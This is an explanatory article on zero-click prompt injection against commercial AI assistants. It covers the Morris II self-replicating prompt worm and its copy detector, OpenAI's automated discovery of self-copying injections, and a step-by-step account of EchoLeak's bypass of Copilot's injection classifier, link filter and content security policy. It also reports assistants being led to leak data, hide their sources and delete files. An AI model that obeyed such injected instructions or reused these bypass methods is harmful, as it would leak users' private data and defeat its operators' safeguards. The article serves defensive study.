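# Zero-click prompt injection exploits against production AI assistants, and how close they came to spreading on their own

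## Prompt injection and what zero-click means

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model. The attacker writes text that the model treats as an instruction, although neither the user nor the software's operator gave it as one. AI assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are vulnerable because they can read emails, calendars, shared files and web pages, which may contain text written by strangers. Since 2023, security researchers have shown on one commercial assistant after another that a few sentences in an email or document can make the assistant leak private data, give false answers or act in the victim's name. Many of these exploits need no click from the victim, so researchers call them zero-click. A further worry is that an injected prompt might make an assistant pass the prompt on to other people's assistants, and so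 spread without further action by the attacker, as a computer worm does.

### What the model has in front of it

When a user asks an assistant to "summarise my unread mail", the assistant's software fetches the messages and passes them to the language model, which can't see the mailbox itself, as part of one long text called the context window. The software assembles this text before each answer. It usually begins with the system prompt, which Microsoft calls the "metaprompt" and which contains the operator's standing instructions about tone, language and limits. Products with a memory feature add notes about the user from earlier conversations. Then come the conversation so far, the user's request, the unread messages, and the output of any other program the assistant has run.

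According to Microsoft's documentation, when a user enters a prompt, Copilot looks for related material through Microsoft Graph, the gateway to an organisation's mail, chats, calendars and documents, and adds what it finds to the prompt. Microsoft calls this stage grounding. The enlarged prompt then goes to the model. Before the answer returns to the app, it goes through what Microsoft calls post-processing, which consists of further lookups and security, compliance and privacy checks. Copilot reads only what the user has permission to read. This stops one employee from using Copilot to open another's files, but it doesn't exclude an email from a stranger, because that email is in the user's own mailbox.

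When the model begins its summary, the stranger's sentences are in the same text as the operator's rules and the user's request. The model works on tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly computes a likely next one. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C concludes that a language model makes no distinction between data and instructions, because it only ever predicts the next token.

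Developers try to mark the boundary between instructions and other text. Chat formats use special markers to show where the operator's text, the user's turn or a tool's output begins, and OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a training method, the Instruction Hierarchy, meant to teach models to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones. OpenAI still calls the problem hard and open. Models learn to follow these markers in training, but nothing in their architecture enforces them. The training may stop most attempts, but an attacker can keep rewording an injection until it works.

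Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an attack on databases that programmers know how to prevent. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of a database command into a web form or other input, and a poorly written program runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this because the programmer fixes the command in advance and the database cannot interpret the user's input as part of it. The software developer Simon Willison coined "prompt injection" in 2022. He named it after SQL injection, he writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), because both mix trusted and untrusted content. David C accepts the comparison but thinks it is dangerous because it leads web developers to expect an equivalent of the parameterised query. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that a less privileged party may always be able to trick into misusing its privileges.

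### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who tries to make a chatbot ignore or reveal the operator's instructions. Any harm falls mostly on the operator. Willison distinguishes this from jailbreaking, which he defines as trying to trick a model into embarrassing output, and complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as somebody else's problem.

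*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks in which the instructions (the payload) arrive inside content that the assistant reads. Microsoft calls this XPIA, for cross-prompt injection attack. In an example from David C, a recruiter's system scores CVs with a language model. Without using that system directly, a candidate hides a line in their CV telling it to approve the CV for interview.

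Greshake and colleagues classified the ways an attacker can deliver a malicious prompt to a model. The attacker can put it on a web page or in a code repository for a search to retrieve, email it to an address where an assistant processes the mail, or trick users into pasting it themselves. The prompt can be invisible to human readers, and it can be a short instruction that directs the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

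Their main test on a commercial product used Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which ran on GPT-4. A sidebar in the Edge browser let Bing Chat read whatever page the user had open, so the researchers put instructions into HTML comments, which browsers do not display. One payload told the model to get the user's real name without raising suspicion. A researcher playing a journalist asked about the weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about the user's plans, work and pen name. Once it had a name, it pressed the user to follow a link with a code supposedly generated from that name. The payload had not specified these tactics. Bing Chat's filter blocked some prompts when a user typed them, but Bing Chat obeyed the same prompts when they were inside a page. In most cases the injection lasted for the rest of the session.

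These are worked examples rather than measurements. The researchers ran the email attacks against mock assistants they had built themselves, with prepared messages and no connection to any real system. So in 2023 there was good evidence that a commercial assistant would follow instructions from a web page, but only a plausible model of what would happen once such an assistant could read and send mail, as commercial assistants soon could.

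### Retrieval, connectors and tool calls

Software can summarise unread mail by picking out the messages with an "unread" flag, but to answer a question such as "what did we agree about the Leeds delivery?" it has to search. Searching a store of documents or mail before the model answers is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Typically the software cuts each document into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the question in the same way and puts the closest passages into the context window. Microsoft's index for Copilot matches by words as well as by meaning. Retrieval is useful to an attacker because a hostile email can sit unopened in the mailbox until a question brings it up, and the attacker can influence which questions do so by choosing the email's wording.

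A connector is a link that lets an assistant read from another service or act in it. ChatGPT, for example, can summarise unread mail only after the user links an account such as Gmail. Microsoft's connectors bring a company's business records into Microsoft Graph, where Copilot can search them. Every connector adds to the private data the assistant can reach, and many also add a place where outsiders can write. Users often have little to set up. According to Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt*, access to work data is on by default for anyone with the add-on licence.

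A model can only produce text, so it acts through tool calls. It writes a request in a fixed format, with the name of a function and its arguments. The surrounding software runs the function and adds the result to the context window, and the model continues from there. In the unread mail example, one call fetches the full text of every message, including the stranger's. If the stranger's message contains instructions, the model's next output may be another call, perhaps to search for bank statements or to send a reply containing them. (OpenAI uses nearly the same example, in which a user asks an agent to answer the overnight mail.) A call induced by an attacker has the same format as one the user wanted, so a check on the format alone will pass both. Some products have a person approve certain actions instead. OpenAI says it often designs its agents to ask for confirmation before consequential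 actions such as making a purchase or sending an email.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a short test for whether an assistant can leak its user's data. An assistant is vulnerable when it has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can send data to an attacker (exfiltration). An assistant that reads and sends email meets all three conditions through a single connector, because the mailbox is private, anyone with the address can write to it, and outgoing messages can carry the data. A much less obvious route is an image in the assistant's answer. The browser requests the image from a web address, and that address can contain the stolen text.

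The test predicts that any product with all three properties will be exploitable, whatever its vendor or model, and that removing any one of them prevents the theft. Willison supports this with 14 cases from April 2023 to February 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Amazon Q, Slack, Mistral's Le Chat, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude app for iOS, and three more from the weeks before he wrote, including Microsoft 365 Copilot. The list includes only successful attacks, so it cannot be used to calculate a success rate. Still, the range of vendors makes it hard to blame the problem on any one company's carelessness.

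Willison also reports that vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by blocking the channel that sent data to the attacker. After such a fix, the stranger's text still reaches the model, and the model may still follow it. Blocking the channel can be enough to prevent data theft. But a prompt that spreads could work without private data, and it needs a channel to another person's assistant rather than to the attacker's server.

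### How much the victim has to do

The term "zero-click" comes from attacks on phones. Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli firm NSO Group sells to governments, has infected iPhones through messages that the phone's software processed on arrival. The owner did not have to open anything, and the attacker decided when the infection happened.

Researchers were already applying the term "zero-click" to AI assistants in 2024. Much of the argument over it concerns EchoLeak, an exploit made public in June 2025, in which one email made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The email does nothing until the employee asks Copilot a question and the search behind the answer happens to fetch it, as Ravia (2025) makes plain in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, the report by the security firm Aim that disclosed the exploit. Ravia says that the attack does not rely on "specific user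 behavior", which is accurate because almost any work question might trigger it. Other accounts overstate this. *EchoLeak*, an academic case study, says the attack succeeds "without user interaction", and Abdullahi (2025), in *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, told readers of TechRepublic that users need not take any action.

Some security practitioners think "zero-click" is the wrong label, since an attack that waits for a prompt needs interaction by definition. The usual defence is that the victim never interacts with the attack itself. A phone has to be switched on before a malicious message can infect it, and nobody counts that as a click; asking an assistant about one's mail is a similar background condition. The defence seems right about what the victim could have done differently, since caution about links and attachments would not have helped. It is weaker on timing, because the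 phone attacker chooses the moment, while the sender of a hostile email has to wait for the victim to use the assistant, and a victim who never does is safe. The delay is only a nuisance for a single theft, but if a prompt had to pass through many people's assistants in turn, its speed would depend on how often those people asked questions.

Reprompt, a later attack on Microsoft's Copilot, shows that the number of clicks is a poor guide to how much the victim does overall. The attacker has to talk the victim into one step, following a link. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Reprompt* points out that the attack then needs no typed prompt and no connector. In that respect it demands less of the victim than EchoLeak.

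From here on, an exploit is *zero-click* if it works without the victim clicking, downloading or approving any part of the attack. The victim at most uses the assistant as usual, which includes asking for a summary of unread mail when one of the messages is hostile. An exploit is *one-click* if the victim must take one action, such as following the attacker's link or uploading the attacker's file. Zero-click exploits differ in how soon they take effect. Some work only once the victim asks the assistant a question, but if the assistant processes incoming mail automatically, the victim doesn't have to ask anything, which is close to the phone case.

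### CVE numbers and CVSS scores

Reports of these exploits often cite CVE and CWE numbers. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies one flaw in a public catalogue by year and serial number, so people can be sure they mean the same flaw. EchoLeak, for example, is CVE-2025-32711. The entry may contain very little detail, and it is not evidence that anyone used the flaw against real victims. A report without a CVE number may still be well founded, because vendors of cloud services can fix a flaw on their own servers without publishing an entry. CWE numbers identify classes of weakness in a separate catalogue, where CWE-1427 covers prompt injection (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026, *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*). A vendor can fix the flaw in a CVE entry without solving the class of weakness it belongs to.

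The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10, with 9.0 and above counting as critical. The base score depends on how an attacker reaches the system, how difficult the attack is, what privileges it requires, whether a user has to take part, and how badly it damages the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. The dispute over zero-click also affects the user interaction rating. Version 3.1 allows only "none" or "required", and EchoLeak is rated "none". Version 4.0 adds a middle value, "passive", for a user who meets the payload during ordinary use, which fits most of these exploits better. The base score does not measure whether an exploit can spread from one victim to the next. Version 4.0 has an optional field for whether an attacker could automate the attack across many targets, but it does not change the score.

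## What a prompt needs in order to copy itself to the next victim

An attacker who automates an exploit still has to send ten thousand emails to reach ten thousand mailboxes. With a computer worm, the attacker has to start only the first infection, because each infected machine infects others. For a prompt to spread like that, five things have to happen in order. Suppose an attacker emails Ben, a buyer at a wholesaler. Ben's assistant drafts much of his correspondence, and his colleague Chloe uses the same assistant.

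### The five steps

*Entry* means the attacker's text gets from Ben's mailbox into the assistant's context window. This happens when Ben asks for a summary of his unread mail, or when he asks for a draft about a delivery and the assistant's search returns the attacker's email.

Next, the model has to follow the instructions in the text (*compliance*). If it summarises them as it would any other email, the attack stops.

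*Writing* means the assistant puts something where another person's assistant will read it, such as an email to Chloe or a shared file. An answer that only Ben sees does not count, and neither does a message to the attacker. Some assistants only prepare drafts, which Ben has to send himself. But many email agents can carry out mailbox operations without supervision, according to *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025). The paper examines attacks that make an agent search a mailbox, draft messages and send them.

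For *copying*, the email to Chloe has to contain the instructions in a form that still works. Models tend to summarise and rephrase, so a payload usually has to include an instruction to reproduce it, and the copy has to include that instruction too. Without it, Chloe's assistant may still do harm, but the chain ends with her. The copy doesn't have to be in an email. Copilot for Word has copied hidden text into new documents.

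*Renewal* happens when Chloe's assistant obeys the copy without further action by the attacker. Her mailbox differs from Ben's, and her questions may never bring up his email. But the email now comes from a colleague, so a filter for outside senders may let it through. To demonstrate renewal, a researcher has to run a second assistant on what the first one wrote. For the prompt to spread beyond Chloe, her assistant must also write and copy.

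Writing and copying together make up *re-emission*, in which the assistant puts a working copy of the payload into something that another person's assistant will read.

### Theft, persistence and copies that the attacker sends

To steal data, an injected prompt has to reach the assistant, get it to comply, and have a channel for sending the data to the attacker. None of this requires another person's assistant to see the prompt, so a severe leak is weak evidence that the prompt could spread.

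Persistence is easy to confuse with spread because in both cases the payload acts again without a new message from the attacker. An injected instruction may stay in a user's mailbox or in their assistant's memory and affect their conversations for months, but that user remains the only victim. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI applications, records persistence and self-replication separately in its table of incidents. It lists GeminiJack, an attack on Google's Gemini Enterprise that could start from a shared document, as persistent, since a search can retrieve the payload again, but not as self-replicating.

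An attack can also reach many people with the attacker sending every copy. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), a study of attacks on Gemini, describes a possible worm of roughly this kind. A hostile email would make Gemini send the victim's contacts to the attacker's server through the web browser, and those contacts would then receive new emails with the same prompt. The study demonstrated the theft and presented the worm as a possible extension. Since the browser channel only carries data out, the attacker would presumably send the new emails. If so, a vendor that blocked the channel would stop both the theft and the spread.

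### Morris II

Greshake and colleagues sketched a self-copying prompt in 2023 and remarked that prompts could themselves act as worms. In one of their mock emails, they told the assistant to send the same instructions to all the user's contacts. The model asked for the contact list, the researchers typed it in, and the model composed the emails. The demonstration went no further than this step, re-emission.

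In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) gave the first laboratory demonstration of a prompt spreading from one assistant to the next. They named the worm Morris II after the 1988 Morris worm, which disabled a tenth of the internet, according to Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models*.

The paper defines an "adversarial self-replicating prompt" as a text with three working parts. The first, *j*, is a jailbreak, which pushes the model to obey what follows. The second, *r*, tells the model to reproduce its input in its output. The third, *m*, asks for something harmful. If G is the model and ‖ means "followed by", the text has to satisfy:

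G(pre₁ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ suf₁) → pre₂ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ p₂ ‖ suf₂

Here *pre* and *suf* are harmless text before and after the payload, which may differ each time, and *p₂* is what the harmful instruction produces, such as a list of phone numbers. Because *j*, *r* and *m* appear unchanged in the output, the output can serve as the next input, and the definition requires them to stay unchanged however many times the model processes its own output. The formula covers compliance and copying, while entry depends on the search that selects emails for the model and writing depends on the email program.

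The payload in the main experiments told the model to act as an email assistant that answers the email normally, reproduces the instructions under a heading, and then lists up to 20 pieces of private information from the other emails in its context. The email program chooses the recipient and the prompt affects only the text, so Morris II sends this information to whomever the victim is writing to, not to the attacker. The harm is therefore embarrassment rather than theft for profit.

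Cohen and colleagues filled the mailboxes with messages from the Enron dataset, a public collection of the energy company's emails. For each of 20 employees, they created a searchable store of 50 received and 50 sent emails. They built the email assistant themselves with the LangChain toolkit and used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash as the main model.

Whether the search retrieved the worm depended heavily on the harmless text at the start of the email. When the search returned 70% of a mailbox, it retrieved the worm 77.1% of the time if the email opened with Wikipedia's paragraph about Enron, but only 19.5% of the time if it opened with congratulations. The model that converts text to embeddings also mattered. When the search returned 60% of the mailbox, the retrieval rate for the Wikipedia version ranged from 19.9% with a small embedding model to 57.1% with Google's.

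The researchers then planted the worm in each mailbox and had the assistant write 3,000 emails, split equally among replies, expansions of a draft and new emails written from a subject line. With 20 emails in the context, the search found the worm, and the model copied it and leaked data, in about 20% of replies and expansions. The rate was lower for new emails because their subject lines did not mention Enron. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the worm would reach a new client about once in every five emails.

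The small mailboxes raised that figure considerably. With about 100 emails in the store and 20 in the context, an email picked at random would be included a fifth of the time. In a mailbox of many thousands, a worm's email would have to match what the user is writing about much more closely, though an attacker who knows the target might manage that. The scoring errs on the low side, since it counted only exact copies, and a slightly altered one might also work.

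A separate experiment tested renewal. The researchers put the 20 employees in random order and had the model write an email for the first with the worm in its context. They placed that email in the second employee's context, and so on. They did this for 50 different orders. The model copied the worm and leaked data more than 90% of the time up to the eleventh employee. The success rate then fell to between 40% and 80% by the twentieth, depending on how many other emails were in the context. With ten emails in the context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at around 100%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell to 64%. This is good evidence that the models of 2024 would obey a copy written by another model and copy it again. But the researchers placed the worm in every context themselves, so they never tested the whole chain with a search that could miss it.

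The tests also left out the user by treating every draft as a sent email. Morris II writes its instructions and the private data in plain view in the draft, and Cohen and colleagues concede that a person could notice. They write that an attacker could hide the instructions with invisible characters, but that the stolen data would still show. Their title calls the worm "zero-click", which is fair if the assistant sends mail by itself, but a user who has to send the draft approves part of the attack, knowingly or not.

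An earlier version of the work used images as well as text. The text attack used GPT-4 or Gemini Pro as the model. In the image attack, which Schneier on Security's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* summarises, the researchers encoded the prompt in a picture that made the assistant forward the message to other people. Forwarding may be the more robust method, because a forwarded message normally keeps its attachments and the model has no long text to reproduce, but it requires an assistant that can forward mail. The later version measures only text and leaves other kinds of input to future work.

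*Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) repeats the text attack on Falcon3, an open model released in December 2024, and reports that it still works.

Cohen and colleagues attacked their own application rather than a commercial product, which they say was to avoid releasing a worm. They argue that Microsoft Copilot and Gemini for Google Workspace have the properties the attack requires: they take in new messages, make them searchable, draft emails from what the search finds, and exchange those emails with other users of the same product. That is a reasonable case for testing them, but the researchers' application was little more than a search, a template and a call to the model, without the checks that Microsoft describes between Copilot's model and the user.

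### A detector that looks for copies

Cohen and colleagues also built a detector, the Virtual Donkey, which checks whether the model's output resembles its input, because a self-copying prompt cannot easily avoid that resemblance. An ordinary reply seldom repeats long stretches of an earlier email. The detector compares the output with each email in the context, using three standard measures of overlap: BLEU, which counts shared runs of words; METEOR, which accepts partial matches; and ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. It passes the highest score on each measure to a small classifier (logistic regression in the version they recommend). If the classifier flags a likely worm, the program warns the user, who decides whether to send the email. The detector needs no second call to a language model, so it runs quickly and uses little compute.

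They trained the classifier on 70% of a set of 10,000 outputs, half of them produced with the worm in the context, and tested it on the rest. It caught every worm and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the clean outputs. This was an easy test because the training and test emails contained the same payload. They then tested it on other harmful instructions, 20 other jailbreaks, and a different set of emails, Hillary Clinton's from her time as Secretary of State. The results depend on where the classifier's adjustable threshold is set.

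| Test emails | Worms caught, standard threshold | False alarms, standard threshold | False alarms if every worm is to be caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same payload, Enron mail | 100% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Payload that adopts a cowboy persona | 100% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Payload that adds a phishing link | 99.3% | 1.3% | 82.2% |
| Payload that advertises a shop | 99.9% | 1.6% | 87.7% |
| Other jailbreaks | 98.8% | 2.6% | 48.6% |
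| Hillary Clinton's mail | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86.4% |

At the standard threshold, the detector works fairly well on new payloads, but on unfamiliar mail it wrongly flags about one in eight harmless emails. In three of the tests, catching the last few worms would mean flagging more than 80% of harmless emails, at which point users would ignore the warnings. Those figures may be too high, because the researchers labelled an output as a worm whenever the payload was in the context. Some of the "missed" worms could be cases where the model ignored the payload and wrote a normal email.

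Cohen and colleagues did not test payloads designed to evade the detector. Having the model reword or encode its copy of the payload would reduce the overlap, though each rewording risks breaking the instructions.

### OpenAI's finding of September 2026

On 25 September 2026 OpenAI reported self-replicating prompt injections against its own GPT models. It had found them in June, while preparing GPT-5.6, using GPT-Red, a model it trained to find weaknesses in its other models. The fullest account is CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), from the Chinese trade press. OpenAI gave its automated attacker the usual aim of making the target model misbehave, but also required the injection to make the target repeat the injection in an openly visible output. The attacks took place in simulated training tasks, many with connectors such as email and calendars.

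In the simplest example, a user asked an AI assistant to answer an email from a personal trainer's assistant and book a session. The email contained hidden instructions to reply only in Spanish and to quote the whole email at the end, supposedly so that a scheduling system could index it. The AI assistant did both, so the hidden instructions ended up in its reply, where the next assistant to read the thread would find them. Morris II relied on a conspicuous role-play, but email programs quote messages all the time, so this payload is harder to recognise as an attack.

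A reply normally goes to the sender, so a worm that spreads through replies would send its first copy back to the attacker unless other people were in the thread. Morris II avoids this because its prompt stays in the mailbox and can be copied into emails to anyone.

In the file example, the user asked for an Excel workbook and supplied data containing a fake system warning. The warning led the agent to delete the report and copy the entire attack into a file. In the Slack example, a series of messages that seemed relevant drew the agent away from its task. It fetched further instructions, sent a token of praise to a recipient the attacker had specified, and forwarded the injected message. The hops in this attack, which OpenAI calls multi-hop, are successive things that one agent reads, whereas each hop in the Morris II experiments led to a new victim.

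The email and file examples targeted GPT-5.4-mini, and the attacking model was also based on it. The Slack example targeted GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found the attack.

CBINEWS's account of each example ends when one agent reproduces the text. Some coverage goes further. The summary of *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes the injections as "spreading across agents in simulations", although the article's examples are of agents copying the text into their own emails and files. *OpenAI 上线新站披露多起智能体失控事件* (杨, 2026) says that the pasted email passes the hidden instructions on to whichever agents receive the reply. That is a sound prediction of where the text would go, but neither article describes a second agent obeying it. Training did not require a second agent to obey either, since the attacker succeeded as soon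 as its target repeated the injection. OpenAI has therefore shown copying on much newer models than Cohen and colleagues did, but the evidence that a receiving agent will obey the copied text still comes from the 2024 experiments.

Cross reports that OpenAI saw no effects beyond simulated tool calls, and CBINEWS reports that OpenAI knows of no real incident. According to 杨, OpenAI's researchers said they published because this type of injection was new. The idea itself goes back at least to the mock email of 2023. OpenAI's new finding is that an automated attacker, once told to look for self-copying prompts, can find them in ordinary office tasks.

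## One email that made Copilot leak data: EchoLeak

EchoLeak targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant Microsoft sells to companies for use with Outlook, Word, Teams and its other office software, whereas the Morris II experiments targeted a program the researchers had built. Aim Labs, the research group of the security firm Aim Security, discovered the attack in January 2025. The attacker sends an employee one email, from any address. If the employee later asks Copilot a question that brings the email into Copilot's search results, Copilot writes private data into a web address, and the employee's browser sends the data to the attacker while displaying the answer.

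Only a company's employees can query its Copilot, but an outsider can email an employee, and Microsoft had several controls meant to stop such an email from causing a leak. In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Aim Security co-founder Adir Gruss says his team spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot. Ravia describes how the team got past each control. The academic case study *EchoLeak*, written after the disclosure by Pavan Reddy and Aditya Gujral of George Washington University, matches each step of the attack to the control that failed. They worked from public material and did not reproduce the attack, so the evidence for what Copilot did is Aim Labs' own account.

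### Getting the email in front of the model

Microsoft's first control was its XPIA classifier, a separate model designed to block likely prompt injections before they reached Copilot's main model (GPT-4 at the time). Aim Labs got past it by writing the instructions as if they were meant for the employee. The email never mentioned Copilot, assistants or AI.

Office emails often ask people to look something up or forward something, so a classifier that blocked every instruction would block many ordinary emails. Ravia thinks an injection email like this one is difficult but not impossible to detect. He partly blames a shortage of training examples, since an injection can take almost any subject, tone or language. He says bypassing the classifier was easy but gives no success rate.

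The email then stays in the mailbox until a search retrieves it. If Ben, the wholesaler's buyer, has received one entirely about staff training, Copilot is unlikely to retrieve it when he asks about a delivery. An attacker could study Ben and guess what he will ask, but Ravia says this gives a fairly poor retrieval rate.

Aim Labs used *RAG spraying*, which spreads the payload over many subjects so that many different questions will retrieve it. An attacker can send a batch of emails on different subjects, or one very long email that the search software will cut into passages. Aim Labs chose the long email and wrote it to look like a set of company guides, with headings for onboarding new staff, common HR questions, leave of absence and so on, and the same instructions under every heading. If Ben asks how to book parental leave, the passage about leave is a good match, so the software retrieves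 it along with the attacker's instructions.

The researchers had considered a subtler method. Swapping or adding a few characters in a text hardly affects a language model's ability to read it, but can change its embedding a lot. With one of OpenAI's embedding models, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match. Two unrelated phrases, "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science", are more similar than that by the same measure. An attacker could therefore write near-identical copies whose embeddings cover the whole range of meanings, but would need to know which embedding model the target uses, and Aim Labs did not know Copilot's. Ravia isn't certain that Copilot's search relies on embeddings alone.

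Copilot is supposed to search an employee's mail, including mail from strangers, so no filter failed at the retrieval stage. Reddy and Gujral call this design a breach of least privilege, the principle that a component should have only the access its task requires. In their view, Copilot should not use a stranger's email to answer a question about internal policy.

Ravia reports that the headings were enough to get the email retrieved for questions on various topics. He gives no rate to compare with those measured for Morris II. In a real company, genuine HR guides would also compete for a place in the context window, so the attack would probably work less often than a demonstration suggests.

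### What the model handed over

The instructions told the reader to find the most sensitive item in the surrounding material and put it in a web address as a value. Aim Labs calls this an *LLM scope violation*, in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. Ravia compares it to a Unix program that runs with its owner's privileges rather than those of the person who started it. Someone with few privileges who can control such a program can use the owner's privileges.

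Copilot's permission system did not prevent this because it checks what the user may read, and Ben was allowed to read everything involved. It has no rule about whose instructions Copilot may follow when using that material.

Ravia wants a separate name for this behaviour because "prompt injection" is too broad to build a defence around. He compares it to the stack overflow, one of several kinds of memory error. Once programmers had singled it out, they could design a specific protection for it. The comparison is imperfect because a stack overflow is always an error, while users often want outside text mixed with inside data. If Ben asks Copilot to check a supplier's quotation against the company's price list, the model has to relate the two. The definition therefore depends on consent, and a guardrail would have to determine what Ben asked for as well as where each passage came from.

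Anything in the context window could leak, including the conversation so far, whatever Copilot had fetched from Microsoft Graph to answer the question, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. The attacker did not need to know what was there, because the model chose the item. The payload that Ravia describes takes only what is already in the context, although Goldman's description of Copilot "digging into internal files" suggests a search on the attacker's behalf. A question about parental leave might bring in little except HR documents. The greater risk is a long conversation in which Ben has already discussed something confidential. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* likewise describes the stolen material as information from earlier chats.

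### Getting the data out

When a browser requests a page, the server normally logs the full address, including any text added to the end. Aim Labs' first idea was therefore to have Copilot show Ben a link to the attacker's site, with the secret at the end of the address, and wait for him to click it.

Chatbots format their answers in Markdown, a plain-text notation that the app converts into headings, links and images. A Markdown link usually has its visible words in square brackets, followed by the address in round brackets. Copilot removed links to outside sites before the user could click them, but its filter recognised only this form. Markdown also allows reference-style links, which put a label in the sentence and the address on a separate line, like a footnote. These links passed through the filter, so Aim Labs had a working one-click attack.

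An image removes the need for the click, because a browser fetches images as soon as it displays an answer. In Markdown, an image is a link with an exclamation mark in front, and the filter missed reference-style images too.

The next control, a *content security policy* (CSP), did work. A website uses a CSP to tell the browser where a page may load content from. Microsoft's policy for Copilot allowed images from about thirty domains, nearly all its own, so the browser blocked the connection to the attacker's server. Aim Labs then searched the permitted domains for a service that would fetch another address on request.

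They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's product for building internal company sites. Every customer's SharePoint site is on a permitted domain, including any the attacker sets up. A function for embedding outside content would fetch any address it received, but only if the victim had connected to the attacker's site and accepted an invitation to view it. Few employees would do that for a site they had never heard of.

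Microsoft Teams had a similar function with no such condition, which Reddy and Gujral identify as part of its link preview system. Copilot's answer contained an image whose address pointed to Teams, with the attacker's address and the secret packed inside it. The browser allowed the request because Teams was on the list. The Teams server then contacted the attacker's server, where the secret appeared in the log. This kind of flaw, in which an outsider gets a trusted server to make a request the outsider chooses, is called *server-side request forgery*. The content security policy restricts only the browser, so it can't block requests made by the server.

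Copilot normally lists the sources of an answer, which might have led Ben to the email. To prevent this, the payload included an instruction to the supposed recipient never to refer to the email, for compliance reasons. Reddy and Gujral say the victim would have noticed at most what looked like a broken image.

Apart from the injection, these are ordinary web flaws. A filter missed a valid notation, and a server fetched addresses for outsiders. Microsoft could fix both without changing the model. Gruss considers that treating a symptom, because he thinks the basic flaw is that agents handle trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process".

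### The repair and the record

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft reserved the CVE number on 9 April, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database. Gruss told Goldman that Microsoft attempted a fix that month but found further problems in May. Microsoft completed the repair in May on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim waited for the repair before publishing its report on 11 June, the same day as Microsoft's advisory. Gruss considers five months very long for such a flaw. He attributes the delay partly to the flaw's novelty, since it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

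Microsoft rates the flaw's severity at 9.3, which is critical, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) rates it at 7.5. Both consider the attack easy and the loss of confidentiality high. Only Microsoft assumes some loss of integrity and some effect beyond the vulnerable component. The published attack changes only the content of Copilot's answer, so the gap between the scores has little bearing on how much data could leak.

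Nobody has reported a victim. Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had not affected customers, and SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports the same from Microsoft's advisory. Aim Labs knew of no victims, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recorded no exploitation. These statements probably depend on Microsoft's records. The stolen data left through a Microsoft server and the payload kept the email out of the sources Copilot listed, so a customer would have had little evidence to find.

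Aim's claim that EchoLeak was the first zero-click AI vulnerability is open to dispute. On the day of disclosure, Willison described it as an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, had shown in 2023 that Bing Chat could leak data through an image, and Microsoft fixed that too. Ravia's narrower claim is easier to defend. He says that earlier attacks either required the user to point the chatbot at the hostile material or strictly limited what the attacker could take, and that EchoLeak did neither. Reddy and Gujral go too far when they write that EchoLeak turned a largely theoretical threat into a practical one, because it was a laboratory demonstration against a real product, as were several earlier attacks.

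### Later leaks from Copilot

Researchers have since found more ways to get private data out of Microsoft's assistants. Some of them affect Copilot Personal, the consumer product.

| Exploit | Product | What the victim does | How the data leaves | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Asks a question | Image request relayed by Teams | May 2025 |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | Follows a link | Copilot fetches the attacker's address | January 2026 |
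| Copirate 365 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Uses Copilot in a shared document | Font request from a preview | March 2026 |
| ChatMate | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Uploads a document | Two-way channel out of the code sandbox | April 2026 |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Follows a link | Image request relayed by Bing | By mid-June 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | Follows a link | Copilot fetches the attacker's address | August 2026 |

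Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* explains Rehberger's Copirate 365 attack (CVE-2026-24299). Copilot had gained a preview pane for web pages it writes. The pane removed image tags but still loaded fonts from outside servers, because the content security policy was looser for fonts than for images. In one demonstration, a user opened a shared Word document containing hidden instructions and typed "hi there". Copilot searched the user's mail for a particular message, wrote a page whose font address contained the message's text, and opened the preview without another click.

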